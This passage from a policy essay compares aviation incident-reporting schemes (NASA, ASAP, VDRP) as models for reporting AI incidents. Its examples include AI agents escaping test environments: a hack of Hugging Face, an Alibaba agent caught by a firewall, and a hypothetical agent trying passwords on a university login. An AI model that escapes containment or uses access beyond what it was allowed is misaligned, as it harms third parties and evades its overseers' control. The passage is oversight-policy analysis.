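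Flores's point about visibility is harder to answer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how, after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Suppose a developer faces a $1 million penalty for an escape, and reporting it properly would cost $50,000 in engineers' and lawyers' time. A waiver that never fails saves the developer, on average, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in a hundred, the waiver is worth only $10,000, so a developer that thinks only about money will keep quiet. Reporting saves the developer money only if the chance is above one in twenty.

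The FAA's detection software is the better guide to this problem, because it records aircraft flying too close together whether or not anyone reports it. Random audits of test logs could do something similar for AI, and so could cloud companies. Flores mentions that Alibaba's cloud firewall caught the escape of one of the company's agents. The training team first took it for an ordinary security incident, and traced it to its own agent only after matching the firewall's records with the training logs. Neither method would reach every model. Matias and Zhang describe a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model might have no logs to audit.

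Many AI incidents also begin with a deliberate choice. OpenAI says it ran the test that led to the Hugging Face hack with reduced safeguards so that it could measure the full risk. *Fausak*, the case of the pilot who accepted an instrument clearance without the right equipment, shows that a safe harbor limited to inadvertent violations could fail to protect a developer that switched off a safeguard on purpose, even if it never meant to break a rule. The current VDRP standard, which excludes reckless and knowing violations, would cover more of the incidents worth studying.

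Finally, the people an agent harms may have rights of their own. Accascina's airspace violation left nobody with a claim, but a hospital whose records an agent has copied needs to know at once, and its patients may want compensation. The Cali litigation is the best guide, because the judge protected pilots' reports but let victims' lawyers ask for particular documents that they needed and had no substitute for. Victims could also report incidents themselves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups among the kinds of incident reporting it considers.

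### One mistake, six reports

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer turns off a network filter to set up a test of hacking skills and forgets to turn it back on. Overnight an agent reaches a university's login page, tries three passwords without success and stops. The engineer finds the attempts in the logs the next morning, but the university hasn't noticed them.

If the engineer uses a channel like NASA's, the report goes to a public body that can't punish anyone. An analyst calls the engineer with questions, removes the names and warns every developer to check its filters. But the engineer has no government license to lose and is mostly afraid of being fired. NASA protects pilots from their employers only by keeping their names secret, which won't help the engineer much if only three people knew about the test. California bars retaliation against some employees who report catastrophic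 dangers, but three failed passwords would hardly count as one. The analyst also can't demand the logs, so the other developers get a warning based on one person's account.

In a channel like ASAP, the engineer reports to a committee of a manager, a government official and a staff representative. The committee can read the logs, interview colleagues and perhaps discover that the filter should have reset itself. The company has promised not to discipline anyone because of an accepted report. However, it owns the logs and could call them evidence independent of the report. American Airlines and its pilots fought over roughly the same issue. The agreement would have to treat logs as part of the report if nobody had examined them before it was filed. Without a union, the staff would also need another way to choose their representative.

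VDRP accepts disclosures from companies, not individual employees, so under an AI program modeled on it, an engineer who reported a violation to the regulator would do so as a whistleblower. The company could then lose its chance of leniency because the regulator already knew about the violation, which would give managers a reason to discourage other engineers from speaking up. The program would need an exception like the FAA's for violations first revealed in an employee's ASAP report.

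If the company reports instead, a body like NASA could keep the report out of enforcement, but it could not hide the company's identity very well or order the company to fix the filter. An ASAP-like committee would be the wrong place for the report because it decides how to treat employees. It could forgive the engineer, but the company would have to disclose its own part elsewhere.

Under a program like VDRP, the company would tell the regulator within 24 hours, confirm that the test had stopped, and propose an automatic reset and an audit to check that the reset worked. The regulator would know the company's identity, so it could check the other tests and make sure the university heard about the attempts. The company would avoid the penalty if it had broken a rule and completed the repair, but it would have little to gain from going to the regulator if it had broken no rule. The regulator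 should inspect the network settings before accepting the disclosure, since Southwest stated in writing that its violation had stopped even though the aircraft were still flying.
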